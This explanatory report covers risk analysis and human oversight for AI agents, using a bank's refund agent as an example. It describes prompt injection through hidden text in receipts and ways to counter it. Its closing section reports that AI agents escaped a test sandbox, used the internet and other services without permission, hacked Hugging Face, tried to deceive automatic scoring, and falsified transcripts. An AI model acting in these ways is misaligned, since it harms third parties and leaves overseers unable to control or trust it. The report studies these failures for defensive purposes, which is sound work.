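| Aviation | No single failure may cause a catastrophe | A limit for each failure condition, according to severity | The authority reviews the analysis before certification and can ground aircraft |
| Medical devices | Fixed technical limits, for example on electric current that could reach a patient | Estimates of hazardous situations and resulting harm | Reviewers trace hazards through the risk file, and regulators compare injury reports |
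| Banking | A minimum amount of capital that does not depend on the bank's risk models | Forecasts of losses | Supervisors compare forecasts with results and can require more capital |

Combining fixed requirements with probabilistic analysis protects against errors in either. The requirements still hold if someone has underestimated a probability, and the analysis can reveal dangers that the requirements miss, as WASH-1400 did with small leaks.

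The sectors also differ from AI in who decides how much risk is acceptable. AI developers still mostly set their own limits. Behrens and Özcan's *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds* finds that government agencies usually set them in nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines, and that companies must then show that they meet the standard. The paper gives limits for core damage of one in 10,000 per reactor-year in the United States and one in 100,000 in France, though the NRC treats its figure as a benchmark rather than a legal limit. British operators must instead reduce risk until the cost of reducing it further would be far out of proportion to the safety gained.

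### How well the methods transfer to AI

The first difficulty is the shortage of failure statistics, which matters less for common failures because AI systems are easy to test. The rule for flight-hours applies here too. If the agent handled 3,000 valid test claims without wrongly refusing any, and those claims resembled real ones, the bank could be 95 per cent confident that the agent wrongly refuses fewer than one in 1,000 valid claims. No comparable test exists for a catastrophe that depends on how criminals use a model.

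Aircraft manufacturers reach a one-in-a-billion chance of failure by combining parts with known failure rates, but AI developers have no blueprint for dividing a model into such parts. Two copies of a model are also a poor substitute for two independent computers, since they tend to make the same mistakes.

Hard requirements can still apply to the ordinary software around a model. For example, an auditor could check a daily cap on the bank's refunds, much as an inspector checks a pump. The cap works because the money has to pass through the payment system. It is much harder to write a simple rule that stops a chatbot from giving someone dangerous instructions, because the harm comes from the text itself. Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove.

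AI also changes quickly. A reactor keeps much the same design for decades, so the NRC can spend months grading a finding, but an AI company may have replaced its model by then. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, has a partial solution for devices that contain AI. It can approve a plan that describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them, so the manufacturer doesn't need new permission for each change. This suits a program for reading X-rays that its maker retrains on more images, but it is less useful for a new general-purpose model whose abilities nobody predicted.

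Open-ended use is especially difficult to analyse under ISO 14971, because the analysis starts from the device's intended use. The standard's method therefore transfers more easily to a specific application, such as the refund agent, than to the general-purpose model it is built on.

Finally, most of the methods above deal with accidents, but AI systems also have adversaries. Nuclear regulators treat sabotage separately. The NRC specifies the kind of attackers a plant must be able to repel, rather than estimating how often attacks will happen, and stages mock attacks to test the guards. An AI regulator could similarly specify an attacker's skills, budget and time, and hire testers to match. This test would go out of date sooner than the nuclear one, because thousands of people can probe an AI system from home and share whatever works, whereas attackers have to reach a nuclear plant in person.

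### The precedent of early nuclear analysis

People who favour transfer reply that nuclear analysts once had similar problems. The WASH-1400 team had no record of meltdowns at commercial plants, so it had to rely on limited data and expert judgement. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, explains that analysts can estimate an event's probability without statistics about the event itself, by using Bayesian methods to combine tests, experience with similar systems and expert opinion. For the first nuclear power plants, the best experience came from the reactors in US Navy submarines. For the refund agent, it might come from the bank's records of fraud against its human clerks.

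WASH-1400 identified small leaks and human error as major dangers even though many of its numbers were poor. This is a good argument for analysing AI risks before the data are adequate, because an equally uncertain study of AI might also draw attention to a neglected scenario.

The history of nuclear power is a weak argument for relying on numerical risk estimates. In a dispute over how likely reactors were to fail to shut down in an emergency, General Electric put the odds at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in three countries gave figures between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A limit of one in a million would have been useless, because the reactor would have passed or failed depending on whose estimate the regulator accepted. The Atomic Energy Commission's staff did adopt informal goals of this kind, but verifying them would have taken generations of operating experience.

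Nuclear analysts also had advantages that AI analysts lack. They could study pumps and valves individually, and a submarine reactor is a better guide to a power plant than an old AI model is to a new one with different abilities. Paté-Cornell advises using experts mainly on the parts of a problem where they have real experience, which rules out many of the questions people want to ask them about AI catastrophes. Nuclear plants also already had emergency cooling and containment buildings while experts were arguing about probabilities. An AI developer that adopted the calculations without equivalent protections would be copying the less reliable part of nuclear safety.

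The AEC also had a conflict of interest. Its leaders hoped that WASH-1400 would reassure the public, and one commissioner, James Ramey, said he would oppose the study if it showed even one death. AI developers that assess their own products have a similar conflict. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave reactor supervision to the NRC, which has its own risk analysts and a risk model of each plant. An AI regulator without such resources would have to take most of a developer's estimates on trust.

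## Turning the analysis into oversight measures

The bank has estimated how often its refund agent's failures cause harm and has set a limit on the harm it will accept. It now has to change something for every scenario above that limit. Ziosi and colleagues count a measure as risk mitigation only if it makes harm less likely or less severe, which rules out insurance. Insurance might repay the bank for a stolen €500, but it would not help a customer whose refund never arrived. (The bank's figures are illustrative throughout.)

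### From scenario to measure

The analysts should follow the order of priority in ISO/IEC Guide 51 and ask first whether a design change can remove the scenario. In the broken kettle case, the receipt reader could write "5 June" instead of "06/05". The agent could then no longer confuse the day with the month, and nobody would have to watch for that mistake. Software can also add up a customer's claims for the same purchase before it applies the €500 limit, so splitting a €900 claim in two no longer avoids the approver.

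Some design changes prevent only some of the attacks in a scenario. The bank could convert every attachment into a picture before the agent reads it, which would stop the agent from reading white text on a white page. A fraudster could still print an instruction in small grey letters at the foot of a receipt, so the bank needs an oversight measure for the attacks that remain.

To place that measure, the analysts look for a point in the chain of events where somebody can both see the problem and stop it. When an attachment with hidden instructions arrives, the bank could still prevent any loss, but the claim looks like thousands of others. Three weeks later, when a shop disputes the refund, the fraud is obvious but the money has gone. The best time to check is after the agent orders the payment and before the money moves, when a clerk can compare what the attachment shows with the payment.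 Wrongful refusals leave more time, because the bank can correct one a few days later by paying the claim.

The analysts then write down the measure, the person responsible, the signal that person should look for, the time allowed, and the evidence that the measure works. Naming a person instead of a department helps, because everyone in a department can assume that a colleague is checking.

How quickly overseers must act depends on how fast the harm grows. If the agent began to pay €500 on every claim, the bank would lose about €7,000 an hour (€5 million over the 720 hours of a month). A bank that could tolerate a loss of €21,000 would have three hours to notice the payments, work out what they meant and suspend the agent, so a daily report would come too late.

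For three of the refund agent's scenarios, the result might look like this:

| Scenario | What design removes | Where someone can stop the rest | Measure and person responsible | Signal | Time allowed | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the agent pay a fraudster up to €500 | Invisible text, once software converts attachments into pictures | Between the payment order and the payment | Payments clerk checks the claims likeliest to carry an attack | Text in the attachment that has nothing to do with the purchase | One working day, while the payment waits | Clerk stops at least 80% of planted test attachments |
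| Agent refuses a valid claim | Mistakes caused by mixed date formats | After the refusal, within the ten days allowed for payment | Complaints officer reviews a weekly sample of refusals with the receipts open | A receipt that meets the rule the agent cited | Three days from the review to the payment | Officer finds at least 80% of valid claims planted among the refusals |
| Approver accepts a forged receipt for more than €500 | Altered amounts, once software compares each receipt with the payment record | Before the approver accepts | Approver opens the receipt and asks the shop to confirm it | A receipt number that the shop does not recognise | Five days | Approver rejects planted forgeries, including some that the agent's summary calls genuine |

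This is a traceability table, which an auditor can use like the risk file for a medical device. The auditor can also start from the measures and trace each one back to a scenario. If clerks countersign every refund to a customer abroad and nobody can say which scenario this addresses, either the analysts missed a scenario or the clerks' time could be better spent.

The analysts then estimate the risk again with the measure in place. If the risk still exceeds the criterion, they have to add another measure, narrow what the agent may do, or stop using it for that task.

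### Dividing the reviewers' time

According to the event tree, hidden instructions still cause one wrongful payment a month after the filter has done its work. Suppose that the bank's reviewers can check 1,000 of the month's 10,000 claims before payment, and that they catch 80 per cent of the bad payments they see. Then:

payments stopped = bad payments × share that reviewers see × share of those that they catch

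If the reviewers choose claims at random, they see a tenth of the bad payments and stop 1 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 a month, or about one a year. If they instead check the 1,000 claims most likely to carry an attack according to the threat model, perhaps because the customer is new and the amount is just under €500, and these claims contain 90 per cent of the attacks, they stop 1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 a month, nine times as many for the same work.

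The checks still prevent too little loss for the time they take. At four minutes a claim, 1,000 checks take about 67 hours and prevent losses of at most €360. The bank may want some checks anyway, because fraudsters would send more attachments if they discovered that nobody was looking, but it has little reason to spend all its reviewers' time on them.

Neither method addresses wrongful refusals, which had the highest score in the bank's FMEA. A random sample of 1,000 claims will include about one on average, but reviewers who are checking for bad payments will miss it, so the bank still needs a separate sample of refusals.

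Suppose that the agent refuses about 1,000 claims a month, ten of them valid, and that reviewers who open the receipts recognise 80 per cent of the valid ones. Suppose also that the 500 most suspicious payments contain 80 per cent of the attacks. The bank could then divide the work equally:

| How reviewers spend 1,000 checks | Wrongful payments stopped per month | Wrongful refusals found per month |
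|---|---|---|
| Random claims, checked for bad payments | 0.08 | 0 |
| The 1,000 claims likeliest to carry an attack | 0.72 | 0 |
| The 500 likeliest claims and 500 random refusals | 0.64 | 4 |

Moving 500 checks from payments to refusals lets through one extra fraudulent payment a year and finds about 48 customers the bank owes money. It also gives the analysts some wrongful refusals to study. If most of these refusals involve photographed receipts, the bank may be able to correct the cause and reduce the sample.

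The 90 per cent figure is the weakest part of this calculation, because fraudsters will adapt to the marking. If only 10 per cent of attacks were still among the marked claims, the targeted review would be no better than a random one. A small random check would also be slow to reveal the change. Even if every attack had moved to the 9,000 unmarked claims, reviewers who checked 100 of those a month would catch an attack only about every nine years. The bank would learn more by hiring testers to send new kinds of attack and by tracing each payment that a shop disputes.

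The amount of review needed also depends on which AI system the bank chooses, and accuracy alone does not predict it well. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study called READY, in which two systems working alone differed in accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, one needed human review of 39.2 per cent of its work and the other 29.6 per cent. At 10,000 claims a month, the difference would be 960 reviews, nearly as many as the bank's reviewers can manage. Before buying an agent, the bank should therefore test both how often it makes wrong decisions and how well staff can identify the decisions that need checking.

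### The OCC's framework for bank examiners

A bank that uses several AI systems also has to decide which of them to oversee most closely. The OCC, the US regulator of national banks, addressed this question on 4 November 2026 in a framework for bank examiners. The framework applies mainly to generative and agentic AI, which the revised guidance on model risk leaves out.

OCC's main principle is that a bank could strengthen its controls as the possible consequences of an AI agent's failure or misuse increase. A bank may classify its uses of AI by those consequences, by the degree of human oversight and by the "transfer of agency", meaning how far the bank lets a system act in its place. The classification does not depend on technical sophistication. In OCC's example, a simple agent that follows fixed rules but can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that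 only helps staff draft internal documents.

For the refund bank, this would mean worrying less about the advanced model that suggests wording for staff memos and more about a ten-year-old program that automatically repays card fees. An employee reads the memo before it is used, but if the repayment program has a fault, money leaves the bank before anyone notices.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists the factors that could enter the classification, including the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers, the system's autonomy and permissions, the sensitivity of its data, and its links to other systems. A bank may assess each use before deployment and again after an important change. The refund agent would score high on autonomy because it settles most claims alone. It would score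 moderately on permissions because it can order payments but can't change account details.

OCC also provides an illustrative method for sorting uses into risk tiers. A bank that draws up its own tiers could distinguish, as Caputo and colleagues do, between measures that apply to every system in a tier and measures that move a system into a lower tier. For example, the bank might require a daily payment cap for every system that can move money. Lowering the refund agent's limit from €500 to €50 might put it in a lower tier, with fewer reviews.

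OCC's principle is sound, but a system's sophistication still matters indirectly. A fixed program with permission to make payments can misuse it in only a few ways, while a language model with the same permission can follow an instruction that someone hid in a receipt. The newest models are also becoming harder to monitor by reading their reasoning. OCC's factors capture some of this, since they include how well people can explain a system's results. A bank that looked only at the size of the possible loss would miss these differences.

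Counting human oversight when classifying a system can also leave the system undertested. Suppose the bank puts the refund agent in a lower tier, which requires less testing, because an employee approves large payments. If the approver rarely notices a forgery, the bank has reduced its testing because of a check that adds very little protection. It would be safer to classify the agent as if it had no human oversight, then count the approver only to the extent that tests show the approver catches errors.

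Morrison Foerster points out that the framework creates no enforceable requirements or supervisory expectations for banks, and that examiners should adapt their questions to a bank's size and to how much each use of AI matters. The OCC also tells examiners not to treat AI as a separate category of risk. Wrongful refusals by the agent would then belong in the same register as wrongful refusals by clerks, making the two easier to compare.

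### Choosing the kind of oversight

Morrison Foerster's summary distinguishes a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output or action before it takes effect, from a human on the loop, who actively monitors the system and has both the authority and the practical ability to intervene. The OCC suggests choosing the level of human involvement based on the consequences, autonomy, reversibility and volume of the work. A bank can also review decisions afterwards or forbid a use.

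Approval before action suits decisions that are serious, hard to reverse and few enough for someone to examine properly, provided the evidence is available at the time. A €3,000 payment meets these conditions if the approver can see the receipt and contact the shop. Approving all 10,000 claims would take about 667 hours a month, and customers with simple claims would have to wait.

Monitoring works better when single errors are small but can accumulate quickly. It is too slow for a failure that does all its damage in one action. A clerk who watches the hourly total of payments doesn't need to understand each one to notice that the total has tripled. The clerk also needs a signal that appears in time, a safe way to stop the agent, and colleagues ready to take over the claims.

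Review afterwards is enough when the organisation can put the harm right, and it also shows patterns that no single case would reveal. But reversibility is easy to overestimate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* treats effects that remain after a system is restored as a separate kind of failure. For example, the bank can pay a wrongly refused claim three weeks late, but the customer may have missed the rent in the meantime.

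A ban is appropriate when nobody could recognise a bad result in time, or when no affordable measure would bring the risk below the criterion. Some customers ask the refund agent for advice about their debts. Its advice may sound sensible to a reviewer but still lead someone to default six months later, so the bank might have the agent pass these customers to a human adviser.

Oversight can therefore differ between tasks of the same agent:

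| Task | If it goes wrong | Can the bank undo it? | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay a claim of up to €500 | Bank loses up to €500, perhaps many times over | Rarely | Hourly monitoring of the total, plus approval for the most suspicious claims |
| Recommend a larger payment | Bank loses more than €500 | Rarely | Approval of every payment |
| Refuse a claim | Customer goes without the money | Yes, if somebody notices soon | Weekly review of a sample |
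| Give advice about debts | Customer may default months later | No | Ban, with referral to a human adviser |

### The overseer as a component

All of these measures depend on people, and analysts can examine human failures in the same way as machine failures. Most organisations that use AI agents also depend on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites research by Pan and colleagues on 86 deployed systems in 26 fields. Of those systems, 68 per cent take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 74 per cent rely mainly on human evaluation.

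*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes several ways overseers fail. Besides automation bias, they are prone to anchoring bias, which makes them more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before forming their own. After many requests for approval, they stop paying close attention to what they approve. Overseers also have to play several roles at once, and many know what the agent did only from the agent's own account.

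The refund approver is exposed to all of these failures. The screen shows the agent's recommendation first, the recommendation is nearly always correct, and the approver sees a summary instead of the receipt. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that overseers remain aware of automation bias, but an approver who is aware of it still can't detect a forged receipt that the screen doesn't show.

Recent experiments suggest that attentive people can fail as well. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports on 36 participants who supervised an AI agent as it wrote code. Some of the code contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. The participants ran tests and inspected the results, but they did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a defect, and they sometimes misread the evidence they had. Their confidence was about the same for every task, although the share of defects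 they detected varied substantially.

The study was small and concerned only programming, but its result probably applies to other checks that a faulty case can pass. If the approver compares the amount, date and shop on a receipt with the bank's records, a competent forgery will match on all three. More checks of this kind will make the approver more confident but no better at detecting forgeries. Asking the shop whether it issued the receipt is a diagnostic check, because the shop will normally give different answers for genuine and forged receipts. The analysts can work out which check is diagnostic more easily than a busy approver can, so the procedure should specify it.

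Better displays may help people oversee agents less than designers hope. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of how people verify an agent's work. In the first, participants used a common type of display that lists the agent's steps with summaries in between, and they missed small errors with large effects. The second tested three other designs and found that focusing on the steps gives useful context but can also lead people to justify relying too much on the agent. For the third, the researchers built a display that shows the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their decisions were not meaningfully more accurate.

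A bank that tested a new approval screen by asking staff how they liked it, or by timing them, would therefore have counted this last design as a success. It should measure how many errors they catch, for example by planting test cases among the real ones, as airports do when software adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. If the bank plants 20 forged claims in a month and the approver rejects 16, the best estimate of the catch rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be from 58 to 92 per cent. After six months at the same rate, with 96 of 120 forgeries rejected, the range narrows to between 72 and 86 per cent. The bank must mark the planted claims in its payment system so that no money leaves if the approver accepts one.

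A drill can test whether overseers have the authority to act, which planted cases do not. The employee who notices a surge in payments at 2 a.m. may have to reach a manager before anyone can suspend the agent, or may fear blame for delaying 300 honest customers. In the drill, the bank sends a false surge through a test copy of the system without warning the staff, and times how long they take to suspend the agent. If they take five hours and the traceability table allows three, the bank can give the night staff permission to suspend the agent themselves.

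*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that people who supervise fast systems may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge the results. The bank could have each reviewer decide 30 claims a month without seeing the agent's decision. This would keep reviewers in practice, prevent anchoring in those cases, and show how often they disagree with the agent.

### Green's argument against oversight rules

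Human oversight can also do harm by making a bad system seem acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green examined 41 policies and argued that the evidence suggests people are unable to oversee algorithms in the way these policies expect. Yet the policies reassure officials and the public that even a flawed algorithm is safe to use when the stakes are high. Agencies can then adopt algorithms they might otherwise have had to reject, and avoid responsibility for the harm. For example, Green argued that rules letting officials override an algorithm give the appearance of quality control without correcting the algorithm.

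Imperfect review is better than none if the agent stays the same. The refund bank's targeted review, for example, cuts wrongful payments from one a month to 0.28. But Green is concerned with what the reviewer's presence allows an organisation to do. Suppose the bank feels reassured and raises the agent's payment limit, so that attacks increase and five wrongful payments a month reach the reviewers. If the reviewers still stop 72 per cent, 1.4 get through, which is more than the bank had before it introduced review.

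Defenders of oversight rules could also reply that people fail because organisations give them badly designed work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* partly supports this. It cites decades of research on designing systems around human needs, and notes that developers of AI agents mostly measure speed, accuracy and throughput. On this view, the remedy is better oversight. The disappointing results with new displays are a reason for caution, but they came from only a few designs, so other designs may still work.

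Human reviewers can also be useful for reasons other than catching errors. A customer whose claim the agent refused may want to explain the circumstances to someone who can change the decision, and a court or regulator may want to know who was responsible. These are good reasons to keep a person involved even if that person is no more accurate than the software. They apply only if the person has the power to change the result, and they don't justify using a system that makes too many mistakes.

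Green proposes that agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the planned oversight works, and get public approval before adopting it. Private companies could follow the first two fairly easily. A bank would decide whether the agent's risk was acceptable before relying on any reviewer, and would leave the evidence column of its traceability table empty until it had tested the measure. Green's argument is strong against a rule that merely requires a human to be present, but much weaker against an approver who has caught 96 of 120 planted forgeries, provided that the bank doesn't use this result to justify giving the agent more dangerous work.

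### Too many alerts

A thorough risk analysis can cause the opposite problem. Suppose the bank's analysts identify 50 scenarios and create an alert rule for each. If each rule flags a different set of just 1 per cent of claims, the 50 rules together produce 5,000 alerts a month. The reviewers still have 67 hours, so they can spend 48 seconds on each alert instead of four minutes.

The longer list will contain more of the attacks, say 98 per cent instead of 90. But if hurried reviewers catch only 20 per cent of the attacks they see, they will stop 0.98 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2 wrongful payments a month, down from 0.72. To stop as many as they did with the shorter list, they would have to catch 73 per cent in a fifth of the time.

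*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI agents that ask for permission before they run commands on a computer. A reviewer who receives only five requests will probably read a malicious one carefully, while a reviewer who has already approved 300 harmless actions is likely to click "approve". Sending every action to a person is therefore not the safest policy. The result comes from a mathematical model applied to real data about agents' actions, without human participants. It supports the general point, but an organisation would have to measure how quickly its own reviewers tire. Attackers can exploit this fatigue by sending hundreds of harmless claims that trigger alerts before the fraudulent one.

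*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls the problem "oversight saturation" and warns that it can exist long before a failure gets past the reviewers. The bank should watch for warning signs instead of waiting for a loss. These include a falling average time per alert, reviewers who approve everything in the last hour of a shift, and a declining catch rate for planted cases.

To reduce the workload, the analysts can use their scenarios to choose which alerts to cut, since deleting alerts at random could remove important ones. An alert for split claims is unnecessary if software now adds up claims for the same purchase. The analysts can merge several alerts for different kinds of forged receipt into one that lists the most suspicious claims first. They can move alerts for failures that the bank can correct later, such as small errors in the amount, to the weekly sample. Anyone who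 proposes a new alert should estimate how many minutes a month it will take to review and say which existing checks the reviewers should drop to make room for it.

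## Reviewing the analysis and revising it after incidents

Before the bank relies on its traceability table, someone who did not help to write it should judge the analysis behind it. The analysts have already used up their own ideas about what could go wrong, and they may also be under pressure to meet a launch date. Even a good analysis goes out of date, so the bank must decide in advance which events will reopen it. (The bank's figures are again illustrative.)

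### What a reviewer looks for

A reviewer can test a risk register by listing possible harms before reading it. Suppose the bank's internal auditor reads the description of the refund agent and writes down ten ways it could harm someone. If the register contains nine of them, the auditor has some reason to trust the analysts' search for risks. If it contains five, the analysts should search again before anyone debates probabilities. Reading the register first would spoil the test, because the auditor would tend to think of the risks already in it.

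The auditor then checks whether the method was systematic. A HAZOP record shows that the team applied the guide word "no" to every step, whereas the minutes of a brainstorming session show only what people happened to raise. The auditor can pick one step, such as informing the customer, and ask which failures the team considered at that step.

The analysts should also have written down their assumptions, with the evidence for each. For example, they might have assumed that customers complain when the agent wrongly refuses a claim. The bank's own figures show this is false, since seven of the ten customers affected each month don't complain, but an auditor can point that out only if the assumption is written down.

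Every scenario should lead either to a measure or to a recorded acceptance that gives a reason, the name of the person accepting the risk and an end date. For example, the refunds manager might accept currency errors of up to €2 until December because correcting them would cost more than the customers lose. The auditor may disagree, since the customers bear the loss and the bank saves the cost, but can dispute the reasoning only if the register records it.

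Finally, the auditor asks who could object and what happened when they did. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group of leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees these decisions. The group can object but can't block a release by itself, so the auditor would want to know how often the leadership has rejected its advice.

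### Safety cases

Some AI developers now write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), the British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and it has since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

A safety case for the refund agent might include this part:

- **Claim:** hidden instructions cause at most one wrongful payment every three months.
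- **Argument:** the agent ignores most hidden instructions, the filter stops half of the resulting payments, and the targeted review stops 72 per cent of the rest, which leaves 0.28 a month.
- **Evidence:** test results for the agent, the filter and the reviewers.

Once the argument is written out, a reader can see that it also depends on the filter working as well against the tricks the agent obeys as against other tricks. If the filter stops only 10 per cent of the tricks the agent obeys, 1.8 × 0.28 ≈ 0.5 payments a month get through, and the main claim is false. This dependence is easier to miss in a risk register, where the scenarios are in separate rows and the test results are in separate files. A safety case mainly adds an explanation of how the evidence supports the conclusion.

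Some safety cases for AI omit that explanation. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published example that gives no argument connecting its evidence to the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks. A reader who doubts that the tests resemble real attacks would have no reasoning to examine.

A safety case can't replace a risk analysis, because it can only address hazards somebody has identified. The argument about hidden instructions would be just as convincing if nobody had thought of wrongful refusal. Feakins and colleagues warn that without proper risk management a safety case becomes "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what the developer already wanted to do.

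The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people reason, and would prefer developers to focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risks throughout development. This is a good answer for developers who start early, but Leveson's warning about overlooking unfavourable evidence still applies to a team that writes its case a week before launch.

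### Criticism of developers' practice

Feakins and colleagues also argue that safety cases for advanced AI concentrate too much on the decision to release a model. Developers typically test a finished model, find no unacceptable behaviour and argue that it is safe to deploy. Aviation engineers, by contrast, consider an aircraft safe because of the decisions they made throughout its design, and test flights are only one part of the argument. An analysis that begins with a finished model can miss hazards that arise during training and testing. It also comes too late to question earlier choices, such as adopting a new design that performs better but whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

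Ziosi and colleagues find more broadly that developers' emerging safety practices often don't align with established risk management and may even undermine it. They distinguish unsolved scientific problems from cases in which people agree on what to do but don't do it. This distinction helps a reviewer decide what to demand. A reviewer can fairly demand a list of the tools and network connections that the developer's test agents have, but not a list of every possible misuse of a model.

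Developers can reasonably defend some of this. The field is new, and some of a model's abilities appear only after training, so part of the analysis has to wait. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the tests in AI safety cases are often rigorous. Developers have also begun to review models earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, requires one review before a model moves from research to use by staff and another before release. The earlier one would catch some problems that a release review would catch too late. Neither would have come in time for the most serious incident of 2026, which happened while the main model involved was still in research.

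### Warning signs before the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had not told them to do so. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) and the accompanying technical report, people at OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for weeks.

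| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with agents it was not supposed to contact, and saw agents using the internet without permission | The leaders who later responded to the July outage were unaware of the agents' message board |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
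| 5 July | A shared software service had failed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | OpenAI rebuilt the service, removed the agents' access and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual use of internal accounts | OpenAI began to stop the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The responders may have decided to continue because they expected agents in a hacking test to do things that look like hacking. Staff can't tell from such an alert whether an agent is attacking its assigned target or the company's own network. They need a written list of actions that are forbidden even in a hacking test, and a rule for what to do when an agent takes one.

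On 5 July the responders repaired the service, but they did not reconsider whether the agents were isolated from one another. Within about a day of the restart, agents had regained internet access and set up a new message board. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion independently and disclosed it on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alert. According to The Decoder, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its models were responsible.

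### What OpenAI had assumed about internal tests

OpenAI's controls relied on several assumptions that turned out to be false. The company had cut off the agents' direct access to the internet, but they could still reach shared services that were connected to it. It expected agents in separate tests to work separately. It also gave them tasks that may have had no solution. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as one that a model had solved.

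The test's creators had already said that some tasks might be impossible. In a structured brainstorming session, someone could have asked, "What if the agent can't do the task and never gives up?" without knowing about the software flaws that the agents later exploited.

OpenAI's policies also covered released models more fully than internal ones. Its 2025 Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only if a model reached the "Critical" threshold. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 applied to released models, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. These rules could easily fail to cover a hazard that arises during testing.

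There was a good reason to switch off some safeguards for the tests, because they can't measure how well a model hacks if it refuses to hack. But this reason doesn't apply to a monitor that only reads the agents' actions and written reasoning. OpenAI already used such monitors on many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but did not run them on these tests.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The estimate is probably optimistic, because the company improved the monitors after studying this incident. The alert would also have helped only if it led to a decision to stop, and the alert of 27 June did not.

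### What changed afterwards

OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, in all training and testing where they use tools. For the most severe alerts, on-call staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, by contrast, the test continued because nobody had shown that it had to stop. OpenAI is also writing rules on which behaviour staff must escalate, who can stop a test and who can approve a restart. It has begun to reward models in training for recognising that a task is broken and stopping.

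eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company also admitted its safety rules were out of date and began to rewrite them. The first round of changes did not stop a research model from again gaining limited access to the internet, so on 20 September OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk* describes stricter controls, under which frontier training now has no live internet access, OpenAI's strongest models continually test the containment, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

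Other organisations had made similar mistakes. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that their models had hacked real systems during tests. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, reported in August that agents in one of its tests had taken sustained action against real people. According to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest tests and, before resuming them, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests in real time, and reconsidered the design of the tests and their environments. The last change matters most for risk analysis, because the other two don't remove whatever gives agents a reason to break out.

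Developers can test revised safeguards by replaying old incidents. In separate work on agents that carry out long tasks, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which a model had previously misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged the cases they missed to be minor. The bank could do the same with last year's fraudulent receipts. A failure would prove that the revision is inadequate, but a success would be weaker evidence that it works, because the designers knew which incidents they had to catch.

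### The limits of disclosure

Executives at other AI companies demanded more details soon after the incident. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI replied that it would publish a technical report once its review was complete. It did so on 26 August, about five weeks after disclosing its role. Some delay was justified because the agents had used flaws in other companies' software, and publishing those flaws before the companies could fix them would have helped attackers. Developers also want to protect trade secrets about unreleased models.

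Outsiders can't judge a risk analysis they are not allowed to read. One compromise is to let independent reviewers see confidential material and publish their conclusions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes one such review. Two researchers from the evaluation organisation METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI and received more than a thousand complete transcripts. They took no payment. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the text, but the researchers could say whether it had removed anything important. They reported that, except where noted, it had not.

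Wijk and colleagues' report differs from OpenAI's in ways that affect oversight. OpenAI puts more weight on the agents' search for solutions to copy, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could deceive it. Hiding the solutions better would address only the first motive. Wijk and colleagues also found that, in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had falsified small parts of the transcript. OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors read. Anyone who plans to rely on those logs should find out why the two accounts differ.

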